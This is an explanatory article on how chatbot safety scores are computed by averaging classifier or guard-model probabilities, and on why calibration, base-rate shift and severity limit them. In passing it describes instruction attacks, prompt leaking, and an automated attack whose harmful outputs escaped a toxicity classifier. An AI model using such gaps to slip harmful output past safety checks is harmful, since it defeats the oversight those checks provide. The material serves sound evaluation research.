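# Chatbot safety scores made by averaging classifier probabilities: how they are defined, what they assume and what they miss

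## How a safety score is computed from a chatbot's responses

A chatbot's safety score is a single number that summarises how safe its responses are, where a response is one message written by the chatbot. Developers compute the score with a classifier, a program that takes a piece of text and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how unsafe the text is. The classifier's number for a response is called its threat score, where "threat" covers any unsafe content, including insults, sexual material and threats of violence. Developers run a large sample of responses through the classifier, average the threat scores and subtract the average from 1, so that higher safety scores indicate safer responses.

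The main attraction of scoring responses with a classifier is its lower cost. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) set out the score for the chatbots of Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to conversational AIs. They wrote that having humans judge responses at scale is "expensive and inefficient". They planned for 10,000 responses from each of five chatbots. With three human raters per response, a common arrangement, one comparison would take 150,000 ratings, and the next version of the chatbot would need new ones.

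A classifier can score a large set of responses in minutes or hours. Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw (a Google subsidiary) launched in 2017 to score online comments, takes about a tenth of a second per response, so it can score 50,000 one at a time in under an hour and a half. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models, and they list its price, its speed and its single, easily read number among the reasons for its spread. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. An unaltered classifier also gives the same text the same number on every run, unlike a panel of human raters.

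### From labelled comments to a number between 0 and 1

A text classifier is trained on examples that people have labelled. Lu and colleagues scored their chatbots with toxic-bert, a classifier from Unitary, which works on detecting harmful content. Unitary trained it on Wikipedia comments from a 2018 competition, according to the model's public page, *toxic bert*. Up to ten annotators rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make a reader leave the discussion. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* gives nearly the same definition.

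The classifier contains many adjustable numbers called weights (about 109 million in toxic-bert). During training, a program feeds it a comment, compares its output with the annotators' label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the classifier can produce an output for text that no annotator has seen. This includes a chatbot's responses, which differ from Wikipedia comments in several ways.

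What comes out of the last layer of the model is a raw number $z$, which can be anything from very negative to very positive. The sigmoid function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function converts a raw output of 0 to 0.5, 2 to 0.881 and −3 to 0.047. It approaches 0 and 1 without reaching either. Google's course page *Logistic regression* says the result can be used as a probability or converted to a yes or a no. The safety score uses the probability, while its main alternative uses the yes or no.

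Many classifiers have several labels. Toxic-bert has six: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. One comment can deserve several of these at once, so each label gets its own sigmoid and the six numbers need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function is the alternative for labels that exclude one another. It divides the exponential of each raw output by the sum of all the exponentials,

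$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which forces the results to add up to 1. Suppose a comment gets a raw output of 2 for toxic, obscene and insult, and −3 for the other three labels. Six sigmoids give 0.88 for each of the first three. A softmax gives each of them 0.33, since they now have to share. Developers do get this step wrong: the change log on Unitary's *toxic-bert* has an entry from June 2021 that reads "fix wrong activation function for multi-label classification", activation function being the general name for operations like these two.

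### Reading a probability from a guard model

Newer scores often come from a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) takes as input a written list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's. It generates text with "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the label is "unsafe", the violated categories on another line.

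That looks like a bare verdict, but there is a number underneath it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a raw output, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax over the whole vocabulary turns the logits into probabilities. Most of that vocabulary is irrelevant to the verdict, so, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, explain, one keeps only the label tokens and renormalises:

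$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.63 to "safe", 0.27 to "unsafe" and the remaining 0.10 to everything else, the threat score is 0.27 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.30. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}$ gives $\sigma(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})$, the same sigmoid as before, applied to the difference between two logits. *PSRT* (2025) uses the equivalent identity for the probability of "safe", $\sigma(z_{\text{safe}} - z_{\text{unsafe}})$.

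Google's guard models add two dials. The team behind *ShieldGemma* (2024) trained them to answer "Yes" or "No" to the question whether a text violates a stated policy, and computes the probability of a violation as

$$\frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

where $LL$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the token, $T$ is a "temperature" and $\alpha$ a small constant. With $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the values behind the team's published benchmark results, this is plain renormalisation. Raising either one pulls the answer towards 0.5. If "Yes" has probability 0.27 and "No" 0.63, setting $T$ to 2 moves the threat score from 0.30 to 0.40, though neither the guard nor the response has changed.

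The method also needs a guard model that gives its verdict in its first token. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, point out that Qwen3Guard, a widely used family of guard models, writes a structured line in which the verdict follows "Safety:". The probability of the first token in that line therefore does not measure harm.

### The formula, on five responses

With a threat score for every response in hand, the rest is arithmetic. In slightly simplified notation, the formula that Lu and colleagues give is

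$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g(y_n)$$

Here $y_n$ is the $n$-th response in the sample, $N$ is the number of responses, $g(y_n)$ is the threat score of the $n$-th response, and $S$ is the safety score. Dividing the sum of the threat scores by $N$ gives their average. Lu and colleagues scale the threat score to lie between 0 and 1 "to behave as a probability", but scaling alone does not make it one. The score must also be calibrated, meaning that among responses scored $p$, a proportion $p$ is harmful.

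Take five invented responses from a chatbot, with invented threat scores:

| Response | Threat score |
|---|---|
| A recipe for lentil soup | 0.01 |
| A mild joke about a boss | 0.04 |
| A plot summary that describes a murder | 0.35 |
| A playful insult to the user | 0.55 |
| A stream of abuse at the user | 0.80 |

The threat scores add up to 1.75. Their average is 0.35, and so $S = 0.65$.

The main alternative converts each threat score to a yes or a no first and counts afterwards. Its result is the threshold rate, the proportion of responses whose threat score exceeds a chosen cutoff $\tau$:

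$$R_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[g(y_n) > \tau]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Wang and Li give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as example cutoffs for their guard software. On the five responses, these cutoffs produce threshold rates of 60%, 40% and 20%. Some rules have an implicit cutoff. For example, *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) counts a response as safe if the token "safe" is more probable than "unsafe", which is a cutoff of 0.5 after the two probabilities are renormalised to sum to 1.

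$S$ changes whenever any response's score changes, while the threshold rate changes only when a score crosses the cutoff. If the playful insult had scored 0.95 instead of 0.55, $S$ would drop from 0.65 to 0.57, while the threshold rate at 0.5 would stay at 40%. If it had scored 0.49, $S$ would barely move and the threshold rate would fall by half. Averaging has the advantage that nobody has to pick a cutoff. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers using Perspective often cut its scores at ad hoc values such as 0.7 and often did not report the value, which a reader needs to compare two threshold rates. However, a threshold rate is easy to interpret as a count of flagged responses, even for a reader who disagrees with some of the flags.

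Papers use the name "safety score" for different quantities. *Safe responses matter* (2026) defines a "Safety-Score" that also runs from 0 to 1, but it measures how well each layer of a model separates harmful from harmless examples. The method keeps the layers that score above 0.9. A high score means that a layer is a good detector, but it doesn't indicate how often a chatbot misbehaves.

### Averaging over categories

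A third method groups responses by type of harm before averaging. *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorted its test prompts into 14 categories. Eight are ordinary safety topics such as insults, physical harm and mental health. The other six are "instruction attacks", prompts designed to trick a model into unsafe output, for example by assigning it the role of a terrorist. The chatbot being tested wrote one response to each prompt. OpenAI's InstructGPT then acted as an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to rate responses, and decided whether each response was safe. The question in the judge's prompt varied by category. For crimes, it might be whether the response breaks any law. A simple rule converted the judge's written answer into a binary label by searching for the word "no".

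The score of category $i$ is the proportion of its responses that the judge calls safe. Writing $A_1$ to $A_8$ for the ordinary topics and $B_1$ to $B_6$ for the attacks, the overall score is

$$S_{\text{cat}} = \frac{1}{14}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i + \sum_{j=1}^{6} B_j\right)$$

In a snapshot of the leaderboard, ChatGPT scored 98.58 out of 100 on the ordinary topics and 98.09 on the attacks. Weighting these by 8/14 and 6/14 gives its overall score of 98.37.

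This formula gives every category equal weight, however many prompts it holds. Sun and colleagues collected 1,070 prompts on ethics and morality but only 162 on prompt leaking, where an attacker tries to extract a system's hidden instructions. When a chatbot is tested on the full collection, one bad response about prompt leaking therefore lowers its score more than six times as much as one about ethics. Pooling all the responses would instead give larger categories more weight. Suppose a chatbot gives 76 safe responses out of 80 in one category and 10 out of 20 in another. Pooled, 86% of its responses are safe, but with equal weights its score is 72.5%. Both figures are valid, since the pooled one describes this set of prompts and the other treats the two kinds of harm as equally important. The same choice arises when the entries are threat scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

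### What the formula leaves open

None of these formulas specifies its inputs, which can affect the score more than the formula does. A chatbot could score well on ordinary chat and badly on prompts written to make it respond unsafely, and both scores would be correct. Sun and colleagues paid crowd-workers double for a prompt that triggered a safety problem, whereas Lu and colleagues took their responses from users' conversations on the Chai app. The score also depends on chance, because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a safe response on one run and an unsafe one on the next.

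The next step is to choose a classifier, which also sets the definition of harm. Inan and colleagues note that Llama Guard has a category for guns and illegal weapons, while Perspective, which concentrates on toxicity, does not. A polite, accurate guide to buying an illegal gun violates Llama Guard's policy but isn't rude or disrespectful. Lu and colleagues had used OpenAI's moderation tool to filter their safer chatbot's training data, so they scored the results with a different classifier to avoid favouring their own method. A classifier's name may not be enough to determine the score, because Unitary warns that the copies of its models on Hugging Face give different results from the copies in its own software library.

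Researchers must also choose which label to average. Lu and colleagues describe toxic-bert as a binary classifier of safe and unsafe text, but it has six outputs, and they do not say which one they used in the formula. Researchers who use Perspective mostly keep only its toxicity score, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Inan and colleagues and the ShieldGemma team both get a single number from several categories by taking the highest score, so scores of 0.2 for hate, 0.4 for harassment and 0.1 for sexual content give a threat score of 0.4. Under this rule, adding a category can raise a response's threat score but never lower it, so a classifier that covers more harms will tend to produce lower safety scores.

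Finally, classifiers differ in how much of the conversation they receive. Perspective takes a short text on its own. Llama Guard accepts a single exchange or a conversation of several turns, and ShieldGemma takes the user's prompt as context for the response. Context matters because, as Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) observe in *HaloGuard 2.0*, whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends entirely on what the user asked for.

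A classifier that is given the prompt along with the response may end up scoring the prompt instead. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test with 250 safe responses, each paired once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. For the guard model LLaDA-Guard, switching to the unsafe prompt raised the unsafe probability by 0.099 and the proportion of responses classed as unsafe by 0.060. Lenin and colleagues found a much stronger effect in an early version of their own guard. Given pairs of one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, and they had to train it further on examples designed to correct the problem.

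Their finished guard gives a probability after every token of a response, each time for the text so far, so an application can cut a response off midway. Lenin and colleagues flag a response as soon as the probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two in a row. The safety score instead needs a single threat score per response, which could be either the last probability, since it covers the whole text, or the highest. The two could differ widely for a response that begins alarmingly but turns out to be a history lesson.

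## When the average equals the share of harmful responses

A safety score of 0.85 means that 85% of the chatbot's responses are safe if the classifier is calibrated on the responses it scores. If the classifier is calibrated only on other text, the score can differ from the true share by many percentage points. The true share depends on which human labelling is chosen as the standard. The harmful share, $\pi$, is the proportion of responses that would be labelled harmful under that standard, and the safe share is $1 - \pi$.

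### Why calibrated scores average to the harmful share

Suppose a chatbot has written 100 responses and the classifier happens to give only three different threat scores:

| Threat score | Responses | Harmful responses | Sum of threat scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | 15 | 15 |

The classifier is calibrated on these responses, meaning that 2% of those scored 0.02 are harmful, as are 10% of those scored 0.10 and 55% of those scored 0.55. The threat scores in each row therefore add up to the number of harmful responses in that row, and the same is true of the total. So the average threat score equals the harmful share, 0.15, and the safety score equals the safe share, 0.85.

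Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves the general case by the same grouping. Let $n_p$ be the number of responses with threat score $p$, and $h_p$ the number of those that are harmful. Calibration means that $h_p / n_p = p$, or $p \, n_p = h_p$. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g(y_n) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} p\, n_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} h_p = \pi.$$

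Real classifiers rarely give two responses the same score, and a group of one response can only be 0% or 100% harmful, so calibration has to be defined over all the responses the chatbot might write. By the law of total probability, $\pi$ is the average, over all those responses, of the probability of harm given the score. For a calibrated classifier that probability is the score itself, so the average score equals $\pi$. The average over a finite sample is close to $\pi$, with some random error.

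A classifier can be calibrated without being able to tell harmful responses from harmless ones. A program that gave 0.15 to all 100 responses would be perfectly calibrated on them, and its average would be correct. Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, mention this trivial solution as a reason not to train a classifier for calibration alone. The program could not identify any harmful responses, and it would give any other chatbot the same safety score of 0.85, regardless of its responses.

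The average can also be right without calibration if the overestimates and underestimates cancel over the whole set. Suppose that 3 of the 50 responses scored 0.02 are harmful, instead of the expected 1, and 9 of the 20 scored 0.55 are harmful, instead of the expected 11. Two of the three scores are now wrong as probabilities, but the total is still 15 harmful responses, so the safety score of 0.85 is still correct. Similarly, Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, points out that a mediocre classifier giving yes-or-no verdicts gets the count right if it happens to produce as many false alarms as misses.

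Cancellation is unreliable because it depends on the mix of scores. If a second chatbot's 100 responses all score 0.02 and 6% of them are harmful, the same rate as among the first chatbot's low-scoring responses, its safety score is 98% but its safe share is 94%. The classifier is the same, but the second chatbot has no high-scoring responses whose overestimates could offset the underestimates for its low-scoring ones.

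### A number between 0 and 1 need not be a probability

A score between 0 and 1 may still be uncalibrated. For example, squaring every threat score in the table gives new scores of 0.0004, 0.01 and 0.3025. These still lie between 0 and 1 and put the responses in the same order, but they add up to 6.37 instead of 15, so the safety score rises from 85% to 93.6%. Calibration is a relation between scores and human labels, so nobody could tell from the scores alone which version is calibrated. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, therefore warn against adding up classifier scores "as if they were probabilities".

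Training pushes a classifier some way towards calibration. Card and Smith explain that the usual measures of error that training minimises split into two parts. One measures calibration and the other, called refinement, measures in effect how close the scores are to 0 or 1. Minimising their sum involves a trade-off, so a classifier can end up with more decisive scores but worse calibration. Moreo describes modern neural networks as typically overconfident unless someone corrects them.

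A common correction is Platt scaling. A developer takes labelled text that was not used to train the classifier and fits a sigmoid curve that converts its scores into the observed proportions of harmful text. If only 40% of the texts scored around 0.8 are harmful, the curve will turn 0.8 into something near 0.4.

Even a successful correction applies only to text similar to what the developer used to make it. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out that a classifier cannot, in general, be calibrated both for its training data and for a sample with a different base rate (proportion of positive examples). This matters for chatbots because harmful responses may be far rarer in ordinary conversation than in the classifier's training data.

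### When harm is rarer than in the training data

Suppose a developer fits a classifier on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses. The classifier gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, and it is right 90% of the time on each class. So 900 harmful and 100 harmless responses get 0.9, while 100 harmful and 900 harmless ones get 0.1. Harmful responses make up 90% of those scored 0.9 and 10% of those scored 0.1, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated on this data.

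The developer then uses it on a chatbot that writes far fewer harmful responses. This is a base-rate shift, a difference in the harmful share between the data a classifier was fitted on and the data it is used on. Assume that nothing else changes, so that the classifier is still right 90% of the time on each class. The average threat score of a harmless response is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18,$$

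since 90% of harmless responses get 0.1 and the other 10% get 0.9. For a harmful response the average is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. If a share $\pi$ of the responses is harmful, the overall average is

$$0.82\,\pi + 0.18\,(1 - \pi) = 0.18 + 0.64\,\pi,$$

and the safety score is $S = 0.82 - 0.64\,\pi$. With $\pi = 0.01$, the average is 0.1864 and the safety score is 81.4%, although 99% of the responses are safe. With $\pi = 0.02$, the average is 0.1928 and the score is 80.7%.

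| Harmful share | Safe share | Safety score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 82.0% | −18.0 |
| 1% | 99% | 81.4% | −17.6 |
| 2% | 98% | 80.7% | −17.3 |
| 10% | 90% | 75.6% | −14.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 18.0% | +18.0 |

A chatbot that wrote no harmful responses would score 82%, and one that wrote only harmful responses would score 18%. The score is correct only when half of the responses are harmful, as in the training data. It also understates changes in the harmful share. If that share doubles from 1% to 2%, the score falls by 0.64 points instead of a full point.

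If 1% of 10,000 responses are harmful, 90 of the 100 harmful responses get a score of 0.9, and so do 990 (10%) of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 responses scored 0.9 are therefore harmful, which is 8.3%. In the training data, 90% of responses with that score were harmful. The score of 0.9 should now be 0.083, and the score of 0.1 should be about 0.001.

Bayes' rule gives the same figure. The classifier's scores are based on the balanced training data, where the odds that a response is harmful are even before reading it. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so reading the text has multiplied the odds by 9. When 1% of responses are harmful, the odds before reading are 1 to 99, so the odds afterwards are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1/12.

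The effect is strongest when the text contains the least information about its class. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, note that if the input contains no such information, a probabilistic classifier returns the share of positives in its training data, which is 0.5 if the data are balanced. A chatbot's 1,000 harmless but uninformative responses would then have the same total threat score as 500 responses that were each given a probability of 1 of being harmful.

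The line in the example, $0.18 + 0.64\,\pi$, equals $0.5 + 0.64\,(\pi - 0.5)$, so the average starts from the training share of 50% and covers only 64% of the distance to the true share. *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models* (2014) proves the general result that, when only the class shares have changed, averaging the old probabilities underestimates the change, and that the error shrinks as the classifier gets better at separating the classes. If the scores in the example were 0.99 and 0.01, and the classifier were right 99% of the time on each class, a harmful share of 1% would produce a safety score of 97.1%. That is much closer to the correct 99%, but it still implies almost three times as many harmful responses as there are.

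Switching to the threshold rate would not fix the problem. At a cutoff of 0.5, the original classifier flags 90% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones, so the threshold rate is $0.10 + 0.80\,\pi$, or 10.8% when 1% of responses are harmful. That is less biased than the average here, but still more than ten times too high. Forman found the same kind of failure on real text when he trained a classifier on 100 positive and 100 negative documents and then varied the share of positives in the test set. The classifier did well by the usual standard, with an F-measure of nearly 90%. This measure combines the share of positives the classifier finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right. But its counts were consistently off whenever the test set was not evenly balanced.

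### Ranking chatbots with a biased score

Safety scores are usually used to compare chatbots. For that purpose the exact figure may not matter, because a bias that affects every chatbot in the same way doesn't change their ranking. In the example, $S = 0.82 - 0.64\,\pi$ falls as $\pi$ rises, so the chatbot with the larger share of harmful responses always gets the lower score, although the differences between scores are smaller than the differences between those shares.

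The argument depends on both class averages being the same for every chatbot. Write $a_0$ for the average threat score of a chatbot's harmless responses and $a_1$ for that of its harmful ones. The overall average is

$$a_0\,(1 - \pi) + a_1\,\pi,$$

and two chatbots can differ in any of the three quantities. Chatbot A mostly makes small talk. Chatbot B answers questions about history, medicine and crime fiction, and so writes many harmless responses about wars, overdoses and murders. If the classifier reacts to these topics, B will have a higher $a_0$ than A.

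Suppose that 2% of A's responses are harmful but only 1% of B's are. The classifier scores 10% of A's harmless responses and 15% of B's at 0.9, and the other harmless responses at 0.1. A's safety score is 80.7%, as before. For B, $a_0$ is $0.15 \times 0.9 + 0.85 \times 0.1 = 0.22$, so the overall average is $0.22 \times 0.99 + 0.82 \times 0.01 = 0.226$ and the safety score is 77.4%. B's score is more than three points lower than A's, even though B writes half as many harmful responses.

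Much less than that is enough to reverse the order. If the classifier gave 0.9 to 11% of B's harmless responses, against 10% of A's, B would score 80.6% and still rank below A. This is because nearly all of the average comes from harmless responses when harm is rare. At a harmful share of 1% in the original example, they contribute 0.178 of the 0.186 average, or 96%. A comparison between two such chatbots therefore mostly reflects the probabilities the classifier gives to their harmless responses.

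Giving both chatbots the same prompts removes differences in what users ask about, but the chatbots may still answer differently. One may decline a question about overdoses in a sentence while the other gives a page of sound medical advice, which contains many more words that could affect a classifier's output. The ranking argument is most plausible for two versions of one chatbot that differ slightly, answer the same prompts and write in the same style.

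Both effects, the shrunken gaps and the reversed order, also occur in text classification outside AI safety. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, tested how well classifiers measure differences between groups of documents. They used 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos, which experts had labelled with 19 human values such as security and achievement. Averages of calibrated probabilities understated the differences between manifestos and news. The experts found Stimulation, the value of excitement and novelty, in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences. The researchers counted labels from the language model Gemma-2-9B rather than averaging them, and these counts put news ahead by 3.2 percentage points.

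### More responses do not remove the bias

A safety score from a sample also has random error, because another sample of responses would have given a slightly different average. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. For $N$ independent responses it is the standard deviation of the threat scores divided by $\sqrt{N}$. Numbers between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which happens when half of them are 0 and half are 1. With 10,000 responses, the sample size that Lu and colleagues planned for each chatbot, the standard error is therefore at most

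$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.005,$$

or half a percentage point. This is a real strength of so cheap a method, and the bound holds for any classifier and any chatbot.

In the example with a harmful share of 1%, the standard error is smaller still. The scores are 0.9 for 10.8% of responses and 0.1 for the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 0.248 and a standard error of 0.25 points. The 95% interval runs from about 80.9% to 81.8%, and the true safe share, 99%, is about 70 standard errors away. With a million responses, the interval would be ten times narrower but still centred on 81.4%. The interval shows only how much the average would vary from sample to sample, so it can't be used to check whether the scores are calibrated.

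An estimator is Fisher consistent if it would give the right answer when applied to the whole population. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, argues that methods for estimating class shares should at least meet this requirement, and that failing it is a reason to dismiss a method. The average in the example is not Fisher consistent, because even if it were taken over every response the chatbot could write, it would equal $0.18 + 0.64\,\pi$.

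The bias also makes differences harder to detect. If two chatbots have harmful shares of 1% and 2%, and the classifier from the example scores 10,000 responses from each, their safety scores should differ by 0.64 points, with a standard error of 0.36 points. That gap is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. With perfectly accurate labels for the same responses, the gap would be a full point and the standard error 0.17 points, which puts the gap at nearly six standard errors.

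All these figures are correct only if the responses are independent. Responses from the same conversation tend to resemble each other. For example, a user writing a horror story will get many dark responses in a row. If the 10,000 responses came from 500 conversations with 20 responses each, and the threat scores within a conversation had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be 2.2 times as large, and the upper bound would be 1.1 points instead of 0.5.

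### Probabilistic classify and count

Machine learning researchers use the terms "quantification" and "prevalence estimation" for estimating what share of items belongs to a class. They call the averaging method "probabilistic classify and count" and usually credit it to *Quantification via Probability Estimators* (Bella, Ferri and colleagues, 2010). The safety score is 1 minus the estimate this method gives. The threshold rate is the estimate from the plain version, "classify and count". Another method, "adjusted count", uses the classifier's known error rates to estimate the true share from the threshold rate.

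Researchers have disagreed about averaging for two decades. Forman wrote that it "cannot work", arguing that calibrated probabilities stop being calibrated whenever the share of positives changes (base-rate shift). He did not test the method in his experiments. According to Yeste and Rosso, Bella and colleagues did find this kind of bias when the share changed.

Card and Smith came to a more favourable conclusion by asking where the labels come from. Some labels, such as the city a restaurant reviewer writes from, exist before the text and influence it. If the share of reviews from Toronto rises, each Toronto review will look much as before, but a review that could have come from anywhere becomes more likely to be from Toronto. Old probabilities are then out of date, as Forman says. Other labels, including most labels for harmful responses, are judgements people make from the text alone.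 If 30% of annotators would call a certain joke offensive, that figure doesn't depend on how many other offensive jokes are in the collection. A classifier that has learned the annotators' behaviour can therefore be applied to a new collection, and its average will follow the change in the harmful share.

Their experiments support the distinction. They trained classifiers on documents from one period and estimated label shares in a later one. Two of the datasets had labels that people judged from the text. One covered how news articles frame an issue, and the other covered whether readers find an Amazon review helpful. On both, averages from a classifier tuned for calibration had the lowest mean error, whether there were 500 labelled training documents or several thousand. Adjusted counts did worse on average than plain counts, and plain counts did worse than assuming that the share had stayed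 the same. With 500 labelled documents, averages from a classifier tuned in the ordinary way, for accurate classification, also failed to beat that assumption.

Card and Smith got a different result when they created a large base-rate shift themselves. They took tweets whose sentiment labels came from the writers' own emoticons, and changed the balance by dropping positive or negative tweets. Adjusted counts then did far better than averages from the ordinary classifier, but they lost this advantage when the shift was small. All the natural shifts in the tweets and restaurant reviews they studied were small. Card and Smith also caution that any of the methods can produce large errors in the worst cases.

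A chatbot's safety score depends heavily on how the developer assembled the classifier's training data. Suppose each response gets one annotator's label, and 1% of the labels in the pool are "harmful". To balance the training set, the developer keeps every response labelled harmful and one in 99 of the others. Out of 1,000 jokes like the one that 30% of annotators would call harmful, 300 stay in as harmful and about 7 as harmless. A classifier that learned this training set perfectly would score the joke at 0.98 instead of 0.30. The annotators' judgement depended only on the text, as Card and Smith assume, but selecting examples by their labels reintroduced Forman's problem.

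A training set chosen without regard to labels avoids this distortion but leaves another. The classifier reduces each response to one number, so quite different responses can get the same score. Suppose that responses scored 0.3 are a mixture of plot summaries, which annotators accept, and veiled threats, which they reject, in a ratio of 7 to 3. The score is calibrated, since 30% of these responses are harmful. For a chatbot that helps novelists, the ratio might be 19 to 1, and only 5% of its responses with that score would be harmful, even though annotators would judge each text as before. Wu and Resnick describe this possibility in general terms. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that the stability of judgements about full texts carries over to a simplified description only if the description keeps all the information in the text that bears on the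 label.

González and colleagues simulated several kinds of change and found no existing method robust to them all. Wu and Resnick show that the two main assumptions lead to errors in opposite directions. Someone who wrongly assumes that each score keeps its meaning will understate a change in the harmful share. Someone who wrongly assumes that harmful and harmless responses each keep their typical scores will exaggerate it, sometimes so much that the estimate has to be cut off at 0% or 100%. A more accurate classifier makes both errors smaller.

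## What an average hides even when every probability is right

Even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated on a chatbot's responses, the safety score gives only the share of them that are safe. Two chatbots with the same score can differ in how bad their harmful responses are, how many users receive them and which prompts lead to them.

### Equal averages with different spreads

If each of a chatbot's 1,000 responses has a threat score of 0.02, the average is 0.02. The average is also 0.02 for a second chatbot with 980 responses that score 0 and 20 that score 1. Both chatbots therefore get a safety score of 98%.

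The second chatbot's developer knows exactly which 20 responses are harmful. She can read them, look for a common cause and block similar ones. The first chatbot's developer should also expect about 20 harmful responses, since the scores add up to 20. If the responses are independent, the number has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 4.4$, so it will usually lie between 11 and 29. But the scores don't show which responses are harmful, so someone would have to read all 1,000 to find them.

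A classifier may give every response a score of 0.02 because it can't tell the 20 harmful responses in 1,000 from the rest, in which case a better classifier would find them. Or the responses may really be alike, with no small set of bad ones to find. An example is 1,000 slightly tasteless jokes, each of which one annotator in 50 would call harmful.

The variance of the harmful-or-harmless label separates what the scores reveal from what they leave open:

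$$\pi(1-\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g(y_n)\,\bigl(1-g(y_n)\bigr) + \text{Var}(g)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains about each response once its score is known, and the second is the spread of the scores. Both chatbots have a total of 0.0196, which is all remaining uncertainty for the first and all spread for the second. A developer can help readers tell the two cases apart, without collecting more data, by publishing the standard deviation of the threat scores (0 for the first chatbot, 0.14 for the second) next to the safety score.

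The threshold rate does worse than the average on this example. At a cutoff of 0.5, it is 2% for the second chatbot and 0% for the first, so the first chatbot would look perfectly safe despite its about 20 harmful responses.

### Probability and severity

A threat score measures how likely a response is to be harmful, but not how severe the harm would be. In the average, a mild insult and working instructions for a bomb therefore each count as one harmful response. A chatbot that writes 20 mild insults in 1,000 responses gets a safety score of 98%, while one that gives bomb instructions in 10 of 1,000 responses gets 99%.

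Some commercial filters report the probability and severity of harm separately. Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, describes both scores for each of four kinds of harm and notes that either can be high while the other is low. In one sample output, the response scores higher for sexually explicit content than for hate speech on probability (0.23 against 0.11), but lower on severity (0.09 against 0.28). Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to a related service, compares the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, though a reader might find the second more severe. That service's filter decides what to block based on probability alone.

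If the classifier detects only toxicity, dangerous instructions can affect the average less than an insult does. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reports a test of ToxiGuardrail, a toxicity classifier, on 1,040 responses to harmful requests that an automated attack had modified to get past a chatbot's refusals. The classifier flagged three responses, none of them among the 48 that counted as successful attacks. Most of those 48 gave harmful instructions without toxic wording. Better calibration would not help, because the classifier would still be estimating the probability that a text is toxic rather than dangerous.

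The two kinds of measure can rank chatbots in opposite orders. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge, decided whether each attack had succeeded, and Perspective API supplied a toxicity score. These are the results for DeepMath-Zero, an open model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

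| Topic | Attack success, DeepMath-Zero | Attack success, Gemini | Average toxicity, DeepMath-Zero | Average toxicity, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic crime | 78.4% | 56.8% | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Violence | 59.5% | 29.7% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Copyright violations | 94.3% | 85.7% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
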